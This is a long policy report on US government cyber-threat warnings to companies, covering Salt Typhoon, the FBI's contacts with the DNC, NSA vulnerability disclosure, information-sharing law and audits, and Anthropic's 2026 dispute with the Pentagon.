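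In their October statement, the agencies confirmed the intrusions and invited any organisation that thought it might be a victim to contact the FBI or CISA. In November, they listed what the hackers had taken, but neither statement explained what network engineers should look for.

On 22 November the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon went to the White House to discuss the attack. T-Mobile sent Simon, who said the group talked about how companies were dealing with the threat. The meeting brought the problem to people who could approve large budgets. But it took place months after the investigation began, so it can't have been the largest carriers' first warning.

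On 3 December, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand published practical guidance for engineers on configuring communications network equipment to make it harder to break into and easier to monitor. The guidance could help a carrier keep the hackers out, but the carrier still needed other information to know whether they were already in its network.

The next day Anne Neuberger, by then the deputy national security adviser for cyber, told reporters that the hackers had hit at least eight US telecom firms and dozens of companies worldwide, according to TRT World's *US accuses China group of stealing Americans' metadata in hacking campaign*. She warned of a risk of "ongoing compromise". The government also scheduled a classified briefing for all senators that day.

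In August 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners issued a fuller public warning, an advisory on Chinese state hackers who were trying to get long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. CISA's acting director said the advisory exposed the hackers' tactics. It came about a year after T-Mobile first received intelligence privately, and companies that had received none had to wait for much of the detail.

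### Counting the victims

ID Tech Wire reported in January 2025 that, besides the nine carriers, 80 other telecom firms had reported breaches and several hundred organisations had received warnings of possible risk. The FBI has since said that the group hit organisations in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

As with Volt Typhoon, nobody has published how many of the warned organisations found an intruder, or how long after each break-in the warning arrived.

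The hackers also stole from organisations outside telecoms. From January 2023 to March 2024 they took 1,462 network configuration files linked to about 70 government bodies and infrastructure operators in 12 sectors, according to ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’*, which cites a Defense Department report. These files record how devices are set up, and the group had used stolen ones to break in elsewhere. The same report covers a breach of a state's National Guard network that lasted almost a year. Each theft was a chance to spot the campaign before the summer of 2024, although it isn't clear when investigators learned of the thefts.

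### What happened after 2025

ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported in January 2026 that hackers had got into email systems used by staff of several House committees, including the one on China. Officials suspected the hackers belonged to Salt Typhoon. The intrusion was discovered in December, and a person familiar with the matter told the newspaper it was unclear whether the hackers had fully accessed the emails.

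Two months later the FBI found suspicious activity on a network it used to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance warrants, as Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) reported in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*. They could not establish a link to Salt Typhoon. They also reported that FBI Director Kash Patel had pushed out experts who oversaw the Bureau's response to the campaign. The loss of those experts probably matters more for the carriers than the suspicious activity does, because the experts would have known whom to call and what each company had already found.

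In August 2026 a bipartisan House report concluded that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States, despite years of federal efforts to remove them. The report connects these footholds to Salt Typhoon (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). The connection may be weak. One of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to the hackers' servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*), but internet traffic passes through many companies' networks, so this doesn't show that the carrier knew about the hacking or helped with it.

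### Why did well-connected carriers miss it?

Few companies have closer ties to the US government than the big carriers. They employ staff with security clearances and carry out wiretaps for the FBI. AT&T, Verizon and Lumen were among the first industry members of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021. If close ties were enough to produce early warnings, these three should have been among the first to get one.

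One explanation is that the agencies had nothing to share. The best evidence is that CISA didn't recognise the hackers when it saw them and the government apparently needed Microsoft's alert to start investigating. In 2023 the agencies may not have known that hackers were inside AT&T's network, in which case even a liaison officer based at the company would have had nothing to pass on.

Another possibility is that the agencies had useful information and didn't pass it on. CISA's first sighting of the hackers is the obvious candidate. An agency can share a hacker's server address without knowing who the hacker is. Easterly said collaboration among CISA, the FBI, the intelligence agencies and companies had become "almost seamless", Cybersecurity Dive reported. But she didn't say whether CISA sent the carriers the details of this "separate campaign", or when.

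In June 2022, CISA received a report it had commissioned on the security of US phone networks, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" and described the situation as "perilous". According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), the agency kept the report from the public for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to release it. It became available through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden, whose office heard about the findings in 2023, argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies and prevent the hacks.

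He is probably claiming too much. One of the weaknesses in the report was SS7, an old system phone networks use to route calls and messages between one another. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said the hackers did not use it to get into the networks. Congress would also have had to pass a law, and the carriers would have had to comply with it, in about two years. The hackers were probably inside some networks for much of that time.

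But Wyden has a point about the wider problem. The report also warned that connections with foreign networks could give attackers "trusted" access, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. T-Mobile's intruders came through a connection with another carrier, though apparently a domestic one. The report didn't describe this attack, but it might have prompted some carriers to watch those connections more closely.

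The remaining explanation is that the carriers had enough warning and didn't act on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) notes that Chinese hackers had attacked the communications sector before. In July 2021, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published an advisory saying that Chinese state hackers keep changing the servers they rent and exploit publicly known flaws. Salt Typhoon also rented servers and exploited flaws in Cisco routers. Easterly blamed known product defects for much of China's success against critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reported that she also thought many carriers depend on outdated technology built for efficiency and availability, not security.

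T-Mobile's experience partly supports her. A few years earlier, the company had not widely used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. By 2024 it required this of everyone who used its systems. Salt Typhoon reportedly stole passwords, which the requirement made much less useful. Simon also noted that T-Mobile, unlike the other carriers named in reports, had no large wireline network and ran its network only in the United States. So it had less old equipment to defend, and its better result wasn't entirely due to better decisions.

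The 2021 advisory, though, was too general to show a carrier that it was a target. Better patching wouldn't have been enough either, because the intruders at T-Mobile, according to Simon, took advantage of the way networks normally communicate rather than any known software flaw.

The most likely answer combines the first and last explanations. The carriers had old weaknesses that they could have fixed without secret intelligence, and the agencies didn't realise anyone was exploiting them until 2024. This assumes that CISA saw the hackers on federal networks fairly late, or saw too little to help a carrier. If it had good indicators in 2023 and didn't share them, the agencies deserve much more of the blame.

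### The inquiry that never finished

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the body most likely to settle who warned whom. The Biden administration set it up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, much as safety officials investigate plane crashes. Its members came from government and industry. In an earlier inquiry, the board found that Microsoft, which helps the government find hackers, could have prevented a Chinese theft of US officials' email.

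The Board was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, according to Wikipedia. It therefore never published an account of who knew what and when.

The missing facts include when CISA first saw the hackers, when Microsoft raised the alarm, and when the FBI called each carrier. Nobody has published what the FBI told the carriers, how long the carriers took to find the intruders after a call, or whether any of them had ignored an earlier warning. Without these facts, it is impossible to say whether any notification to a carrier met all five tests of an actionable warning. The notifications were presumably specific, since the agencies had copies of the hackers' servers, but AT&T and Verizon may already have heard from Microsoft.

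The Board might not have found all the answers, because it couldn't compel companies to hand over evidence and it depended on support from CISA, whose own conduct was part of the question. In March 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security asked the Department of Homeland Security for documents on the federal response, which could show when CISA first spotted Salt Typhoon and whom it told. The carriers' own records would be needed to establish what they did with the warnings.

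## What do audits and earlier cases show?

Government auditors have compared how agencies across the government share threat information, and four older cases show what happened when a specific warning or request for help arrived. The audits document problems better than they show whether anyone was protected.

### GAO's comparison of methods

For its 2023 review, GAO interviewed officials from 14 federal agencies and representatives of seven outside bodies. It asked open-ended questions about what helped or hindered sharing, sorted the answers into categories, and reported the problems that at least seven of the 21 raised.

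| Problem | Federal agencies (of 14) | Outside bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Limited voluntary sharing by companies | 9 | 0 |
| Lack of actionable information | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

Each side seems to have noticed the other's failings more than its own. Nine agencies complained that companies don't volunteer enough information, but none of the outside bodies did. More than half of the outside bodies said the information they received wasn't actionable, compared with about a third of the agencies. The numbers are small, and an organization that didn't mention a problem may still have had it. The outside bodies were industry councils, information-sharing centres and a council of state and local governments, so GAO's counts don't include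 any individual company that had received a warning.

GAO also sorted the agencies' work into 11 methods. All 14 agencies gave briefings and issued alerts or similar products, while only three ran collaboration centres like the NSA's. CISA used all 11 methods. Some methods had few participants. For example, the Energy Department offered an intrusion-detection programme to more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas operators, but only 68 energy organisations were taking part in June 2022. GAO compared the methods by how many agencies used them and didn't test which ones stopped more intrusions.

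GAO had reported problems with trust and funding, and barriers to sharing, as early as 2004. Because these problems had lasted so long, it questioned whether agencies were using the right mix of methods and made two recommendations, both of which it still lists as open.

The first is the call for outcome measures. The Office of the National Cyber Director disagreed with it, objecting that no validated measures of this kind exist, according to HSToday. In December 2024, however, the office told GAO that it was working to include such measures in its plan for fiscal 2026.

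GAO's second recommendation is that CISA assess whether some methods should be dropped in favour of others. CISA sent GAO agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings, among other documents. GAO considers the recommendation partially addressed, because CISA hasn't shown that it compared these briefings with the other methods. CISA seems to have added briefings without first finding out whether the existing ones worked.

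### The inspectors general

The 2015 Act requires the inspectors general of six departments and ODNI to report on threat sharing every two years. Their latest joint report, IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. The auditors interviewed officials, reviewed policies and tested examples where they thought it necessary. They concluded that sharing had improved and made no recommendations. (One of the contributing audits, on CISA's automated feed, did make one.)

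The favourable verdict depends partly on how the auditors defined "timely" sharing, which could be in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible". An agency that spends two months declassifying a server address could meet that standard, even if the attackers moved to another server in the first week.

The detailed findings are less favourable than the overall verdict. Treasury's security centre said information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. In May 2023, the Defense Intelligence Agency couldn't act on one report because the information in it was inaccurate. Another part of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough information to act on. These recipients are all federal bodies, which should be easier to warn than a company with no staff who hold security clearances.

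The report also counts security clearances that agencies authorised so they could share threat information with people in the private sector. Homeland Security authorised 256 in 2023 and 396 in 2024, the year after CISA stopped sharing classified indicators. The FBI authorised 12 in 2023 and reported 19 for 2024, seven of which were still awaiting a decision. The clearances may have been useful for classified briefings, but the count doesn't show what anyone learned from those briefings.

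Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) rates the department's sharing as adequate, but the security centre told the auditors that many partners sent "inaccurate, sloppy and/or unspecific reporting" that could overwhelm its staff. Some partners passed on tips from trusted third parties without checking them, and the tips turned out not to be threats.

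Over two years the centre issued four early warnings of its own, one of them to the financial sector. Another Treasury office, which handles relations with banks, sent out 118 products. The auditors read all 122 and checked them for personal data, classification and timeliness. They interviewed Treasury officials, but they don't report asking a bank whether it had found or blocked anything.

Other reviews are similarly favourable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short summary of earlier work, reports that the policies adopted under the 2015 Act contributed positively to sharing. DOE OIG's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. According to CyberScoop, the previous joint report, covering 2021 and 2022, found that agencies' policies were "sufficient" but that old barriers remained. An agency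 can apparently pass these audits for years even if nobody knows how many intrusions its warnings stopped.

### Google asks the NSA for help

In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that hackers from China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. When it disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010, it said that the hackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies and that it was notifying those companies and working with US authorities.

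The Washington Post reported in February that Google had approached the NSA soon after the attack. The two were finalising an agreement for the agency to help analyse it without seeing users' searches or emails. The negotiations had taken weeks, and Microsoft had patched the browser flaw the hackers used before the report appeared.

It isn't known what the NSA told Google, or whether the information helped. The privacy group EPIC requested records of the relationship, but the NSA refused to confirm or deny having any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012.

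No public evidence shows that the NSA warned Google before the break-in. A company raised the alarm, as Microsoft did in both Typhoon cases. The case does support having an agreement in place beforehand, since Google and the NSA had to negotiate theirs after the theft.

### The FBI calls the Democratic National Committee

The FBI's approach to the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party's national organisation, is unusually well documented, although the DNC isn't a company. In September 2015 an FBI agent rang the DNC's main switchboard and was put through to the help desk, then to the IT director, Yared Tamene. The House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017) records his sworn account of what followed.

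The agent said the network might contain hackers known as the Dukes, and asked Tamene to look for traffic to a web address with a particular ending. He didn't give the times, destination address, or source computer for the traffic. Tamene's team searched the logs and found nothing. They also found one article about the Dukes, by a security company, but it didn't lead them to the intruders.

The FBI knew much more about the Dukes than Tamene's team could learn from one article. The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon* reports that the FBI had spent years trying to remove the group, which it linked to the Russian government, from unclassified email systems at the White House and the State Department.

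The agent contacted Tamene at least once a month until January 2016, when they met in person. Each time, the agent described similar activity. Tamene understood that the information came from other intelligence agencies and was already three weeks to a month old. He found it "frustrating in how redacted it was", though he was grateful for the calls. He rated his concern four or five out of ten. It reached ten in April, when his team found evidence of an intrusion.

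The agent had also asked Tamene to investigate quietly, so the hackers wouldn't know anyone suspected them. Tamene therefore told his supervisor about the calls only in person or by phone. This was sensible if the hackers were reading the DNC's email, but it left no written warning to pass up to the party's leaders. Meanwhile, Tamene got approval for a new firewall in case the old one wasn't recording enough. The new firewall went into use in March, six months after the first call.

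The DNC moved much faster after the discovery. Shawn Henry of the security company CrowdStrike told the House of Representatives that on 30 April a contact had asked him for help with a client's network. By mid-June CrowdStrike had helped the DNC remove the hackers, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. The clean-up took about six weeks, compared with roughly seven months between the FBI's first call and the discovery.

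The warning also spread slowly inside the government. National security adviser Susan Rice and White House cyber coordinator Michael Daniel told the Senate committee that they first learned of the intrusion from the press in June. WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the DNC's emails the next month.

A faster response in 2015 might not have prevented the leak. The first calls were about the Dukes, but a different Russian group, from military intelligence, entered the network only in April 2016 and stole the material that was later published. Still, if the DNC had brought in specialists in autumn 2015, it would probably have had better monitoring when the second group arrived.

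### The NSA tells Microsoft about a Windows flaw

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which show that a website or program comes from the organisation it claims to. The NSA had found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker could have used it to make malware look like software from a trusted company.

The flaw involved elliptic curve cryptography. An authority that issues certificates has a secret number, *d*, and multiplies an agreed starting point on the curve, *G*, by it to get a public key, *Q* = *dG*. Finding *d* from *Q* and *G* is practically impossible. Windows checked that a certificate's *Q* matched the trusted one, but it didn't properly check that the certificate used the agreed *G*. A forger could therefore pick their own secret number, *d′*, and calculate a different starting point, *G′*, so that *Q* = *d′G′*. Windows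 would then accept the forger's signature as the authority's.

Microsoft had seen no attacks that used the flaw. The NSA published its own advisory the same day, and CISA gave federal civilian agencies ten business days to install the patch. Independent researchers demonstrated working forgeries within about two days, so organisations that put off the update were soon at greater risk.

By contrast, the NSA reportedly exploited an earlier Windows flaw for more than five years with a hacking tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft only after it feared that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to spread through hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers.

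The NSA's 2020 warning to Microsoft came before any known attack, though the agency hasn't said how long it knew about the flaw before reporting it. The warning was also easier to deliver, because Microsoft has a team that handles such reports and the NSA didn't have to reveal whom it was watching or persuade anyone that an intruder was in their network.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The agencies warned American companies about Russia in several ways in the months around its invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The most specific public case involves WatchGuard, a Seattle company that makes firewalls. WatchGuard says the FBI told it in November 2021 that hackers had turned some of its devices into a botnet.

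On 23 February, US and British agencies linked the botnet to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, and WatchGuard, which had received a warning, released tools to find and remove the malware. Many of its customers didn't act on the warnings they received. The Justice Department later said that owners had fixed thousands of devices, but that most of those originally infected still had the malware in mid-March. The FBI then got a court's permission to remove it from the devices that controlled the botnet.

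Other warnings were broader. CISA, the FBI and the NSA published an advisory on Russian hacking methods in January. According to GAO, CISA and the FBI held a conference call with infrastructure operators in March about the threat and how to reduce it. On 21 March, President Biden said intelligence suggested that Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks. Anne Neuberger, by then at the White House, said agencies had given classified briefings to more than 100 companies the week before, but stressed that an attack wasn't certain.

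These warnings didn't prevent the main cyberattack on an American company at the start of the war. On the day of the invasion, Russian hackers attacked a satellite network owned by Viasat, a California company, and disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Nobody has published evidence that an agency had told Viasat it was a target.

No known destructive Russian attack on American infrastructure followed. The warnings may have helped by getting companies to patch their systems, or Russia may have held back for fear of retaliation. It may also never have planned such an attack.

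### What separates success from failure?

| Test | Google, 2009–10 | DNC, from 2015 | Microsoft, 2020 | Russia, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | No known warning from the NSA | Partly: a named target, but few details to search for | Yes: an exact flaw | WatchGuard, yes; broad warnings, mostly no |
| Early | No: the NSA's help came after the theft | Late for the first intrusion, but before the second | Yes: before any known attack | Before the invasion, but after hackers had infected WatchGuard's devices |
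| Reached someone able to act | Google itself sought help | Partly: the IT director, but not the party's leaders | Yes | WatchGuard, yes; others unknown |
| New to the recipient | Unknown | Yes | Apparently | WatchGuard, apparently; others unknown |
| Documented action | None known to result from the NSA's help | Searches that found nothing, and a new firewall | Yes: a patch | WatchGuard, yes: removal tools; others, little |

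Only Microsoft's case passes all five tests, and WatchGuard's comes close. In both cases, an agency told a company about a problem in its own product, and the company had engineers who could investigate and fix it.

An organization warned that it is a target also needs to know what to search for. The FBI told the DNC it had a problem but left out details that would have narrowed the search. Classification probably explains part of that omission. Treasury officials told the IC OIG that declassified information often reached them without context.

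The DNC also lacked an established contact with the authority to act on a warning. Tamene knew of no earlier contact between the FBI and the DNC on cybersecurity. He took the calls seriously, but as an IT contractor with a vague warning, he was in a weak position to demand an expensive search. The Senate Intelligence Committee notes that the FBI eventually approached the DNC's leaders. A call to the chief executive in September, with Tamene on the line, might have brought in CrowdStrike months sooner.

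The ability to investigate may matter most. Google could find the intruders without help, while the DNC and the utility in Littleton needed outside specialists. An agency can partly make up for a recipient's weakness by sending staff, as the FBI and CISA did at Littleton. But there are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed. Microsoft had all three advantages, so its success doesn't show which ones it needed.

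### Why is the public record unreliable?

Successful warnings are hard to count because they often leave no clear evidence. If a company blocks a server before hackers use it, its logs may contain a failed connection or nothing at all, and the company can't be sure the attack would have succeeded. It is similarly hard to tell whether the Russia warnings caused the quiet that followed them.

Because secrecy hides other successes, the true number of useful warnings is almost certainly higher than the published number, perhaps much higher. The NSA had reported other flaws before the Windows flaw, but this was the first for which it accepted public credit from Microsoft. At the end of 2019, the agency had no publicly credited disclosures.

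Agencies choose which successes to publish, and they rarely say how many other warnings they sent. Suppose one agency stops 40 intrusions with 50 warnings and another stops 40 with 5,000. Both could publish five success stories, even though the first agency's warnings are a hundred times as likely to stop an intrusion.

The best-documented failures are known from official inquiries. Congress questioned the people involved in the DNC case, and the evidence of late FBI notifications comes from the 2019 audit. Investigators tend to look into disasters, so their cases may make warnings look less effective than they are. Combining these failures with the successes that agencies choose to publicize doesn't produce a fair sample, because nobody knows how much each kind of selection distorts the result.

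An auditor with access to secret files could do better by randomly sampling warnings, including those that agencies decided not to send. For each warning that was sent, the auditor would ask the recipient when it arrived, whether it contained new information, and what the recipient did next. The auditor could publish the results as totals, without naming a company or revealing a source.

The intelligence inspectors general are well placed to question the companies that receive intelligence, since they already examine classified sharing. Their current questions were written for agencies, so they would need new ones for companies. They would also have to follow up with companies that didn't answer, because a company that ignored a warning and then lost its data has little reason to reply.

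## Why do companies and agencies hold back?

Companies have reasons for not volunteering as much information as agencies would like, and many of those reasons come from their lawyers.

### What worries a company's lawyers

Suppose Tarn Optics, the invented lens maker, finds a strange server address in its logs, along with emails the attackers sent to its staff. Passing these to the government could protect other companies, but it could also expose Tarn to lawsuits, antitrust claims, regulators and public-records requests. The 2015 Act addressed these four risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

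An employee whose emails were in the material could sue Tarn for handing them over. But the Act blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which require Tarn to remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat. It also creates no duty to act on a warning. Customers can still sue Tarn over the break-in itself.

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that shares information with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs. If it sends a server address straight to the NSA or the FBI instead, it keeps the Act's other protections but usually can't rely on this one. This is a problem for both agencies, which want companies to contact them directly.

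Antitrust law could be a problem if Tarn shares information with rival lens makers, because regular private meetings between competitors can look like a cartel. The Act exempts exchanges made for cybersecurity, but not price-fixing or dividing up a market. The fear may have been exaggerated, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed threat sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law.

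The Act exempts what Tarn sent from federal and state disclosure laws, so a competitor or journalist can't use a public-records request to force its release. Tarn also keeps its trade-secret protection when it shares the material.

Regulators may not use what a company shares under the Act to punish its lawful activities, but they may use it when writing new security rules. They can also still act on facts they learn elsewhere. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, over what it had told investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims, and the Commission dropped the rest in 2025. The Act would have done little to protect SolarWinds, because the case was largely about its public statements.

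Congress couldn't do much to keep foreign customers from leaving. If a German hospital hears that its supplier shares information with American intelligence, it can buy from someone else.

The Act also protects only certain kinds of information, mainly indicators and defensive measures. It doesn't specifically mention AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies exchange threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants Congress to add distillation attacks to them, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

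### A law that keeps expiring

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and its protections lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service report. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed a further extension on 3 February. Mondaq reported that this extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but a lawyer advising them in October 2025 couldn't have known Congress would do this.

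The February extension ran to 30 September 2026, and another stopgap moved the expiry to 11 December. In early December, negotiators were discussing a funding measure that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. That measure could also extend the Act, as earlier funding measures did.

Members of both parties support a longer renewal of the 2015 Act, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with CISA, the agency with the same initials.

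The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035. It would also add a definition of AI and require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate version would not renew the Act. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that thirty-five business groups asked negotiators in November to keep the House's text.

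It is less clear how much damage the uncertainty has done. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act companies might share less, and that the market for some security services "may collapse". Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. His members already have contracts and habits of sharing, so they are the least likely to stop.

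The effect could be larger for new programmes. Gold Eagle is a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. Industry associations say the administration has made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The associations were lobbying for renewal, but their concern is reasonable because a company joining a new exchange has to decide whether to build systems and sign agreements that rely on a law with only weeks left to run.

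### The council that closed in March 2025

The Act mostly protects the exchange of technical data. For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave companies and agencies a forum for longer private discussions. Homeland Security set it up in 2006 and renewed its charter as recently as September 2024, according to CISA. Under it, industries such as water and energy formed their own councils, which met with matching groups of government officials.

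The council's main legal benefit was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public. This let a power company describe a weakness to officials privately. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the council in March 2025. The oil and natural gas industry then stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Representatives of several other industries said they had stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. This is better evidence of harm than anything yet known about the Act's lapses, because at least one industry identified what it had stopped sharing.

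The replacement, launched on 1 July 2026, is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It adds councils for regions, cross-sector problems, and industries that span several sectors. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists data centre operators and advanced technology firms among the businesses that had no obvious place in the old structure. The alliance has a renewable two-year term.

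The Secretary also exempted the new body from the open-meetings law, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. FDD reports that the body keeps the old council's legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the liability protections that made companies willing to speak. The two outlets may mean different things by "protections", since closing a meeting to the public doesn't stop a regulator in the room from following up on what a company says. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's information-sharing centre, wants the government to address that legal exposure.

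Industries used to choose their own council representatives, but CISA's director now approves the members and can appoint more. This could let CISA assemble a council quickly during an attack, but it could also make members less candid if they think they might lose their seats for being critical.

### What agencies keep back

Agencies hold back information mainly to protect their sources, which is why they strip identifying detail from a report before releasing it. Criminal investigations are another reason. Investigators may not want a suspect to learn that they have found a server, and federal law makes grand jury material secret. A call to the wrong manager could also alert an employee suspected of theft.

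Agencies also worry about fairness between competitors. If the NSA tells one chipmaker how hackers are stealing designs but doesn't tell its rival, it gives the first company a commercial advantage. A 2014 presidential directive barred US agencies from collecting foreign companies' trade secrets to help American firms compete. It didn't bar security warnings, but it shows how sensitive the government is to appearing to work for particular businesses.

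The simplest solution is to give the same warning to every company facing the same threat. That works for sharing a server address, but less well if the warning is based on a break-in at another company, because a rival might guess which one. Equal treatment can also delay a warning if officials wait for a version suitable for everyone. An urgent call to the known target, followed by a general notice, would be better for the target and only a little less fair to the others.

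### When the NSA finds a flaw

The NSA sometimes wants to keep a software flaw secret so it can use the flaw to spy. If it tells the software's maker, the maker can fix the flaw for everyone, including the foreign officials and hackers the NSA is watching. But keeping the flaw secret leaves American companies exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The current rules, which the White House published in November 2017, apply to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known.

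1. The agency that has the flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA, which runs the process's secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
2. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. The participants include Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and Energy as well as the CIA, the Defense Department and the Justice Department.
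3. If they disagree, their experts discuss the flaw, normally within seven business days. A review board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board must reconsider it every year.

The board weighs how widely people use the affected product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. It sets these against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and also considers the effect on American companies and relations with allies. The rules favor disclosure by default but make exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners, so an agency that buys a hacking tool may be unable to report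 the flaw the tool exploits.

The likelihood of rediscovery is particularly hard to estimate. In 2017, RAND researchers studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of reported flaws and estimated 15 to 20 percent. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over five years, that is about 25 percent at RAND's rate and 56 percent at a yearly rate of 15 percent. The NSA reportedly kept the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years.

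Both estimates predate AI systems that are good at finding flaws. The business groups lobbying for the 2015 Act argue that such systems have drastically shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack. If they are right, the chance of rediscovery has probably risen, which strengthens the case for telling the maker early.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, and that the rest included some that makers had fixed before it could tell them. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years and withheld. It didn't publish how many it was still withholding. Even a complete count wouldn't show how serious the flaws were, and a single flaw in Windows can matter more than dozens in obscure products.

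### Four roles, one government

A company may get security advice from the government, sell to it, and be investigated and punished by it in the same year. The 2015 Act tries to separate some of these roles, for example by barring agencies from making a federal contract conditional on a company sharing indicators. But a company dealing with several agencies still has reason to wonder whether what it tells one will affect how another treats it.

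In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that gave technology companies good reason to worry. The documents described Prism, a programme through which the NSA obtained foreign users' communications from companies including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The companies were responding to legal demands and denied giving the agency direct access to their servers. In October, less than four years after Google had asked the NSA for help against Chinese hackers, the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had also secretly tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.

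The government said in its defence that it was collecting intelligence on foreigners, under programmes that courts or executive rules allowed. This did not reassure the companies, since most of their users were foreign. Google sped up its work to encrypt traffic between data centres, and Microsoft promised similar measures. In 2014 Germany announced that it would end a government contract with Verizon, partly because of the disclosures. One think tank had predicted that US cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. American companies still went on to dominate the cloud market, so a company doesn't always lose much business when foreign customers are angry.

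Anthropic's disputes with Washington in 2026 are a more recent example. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that AI made possible a kind of domestic surveillance that the law had not yet adapted to.

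The Pentagon replied that it didn't intend to use the models in these ways, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military decisions. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage military systems. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during an operation. The company said it couldn't do this once the military was running them.

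In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

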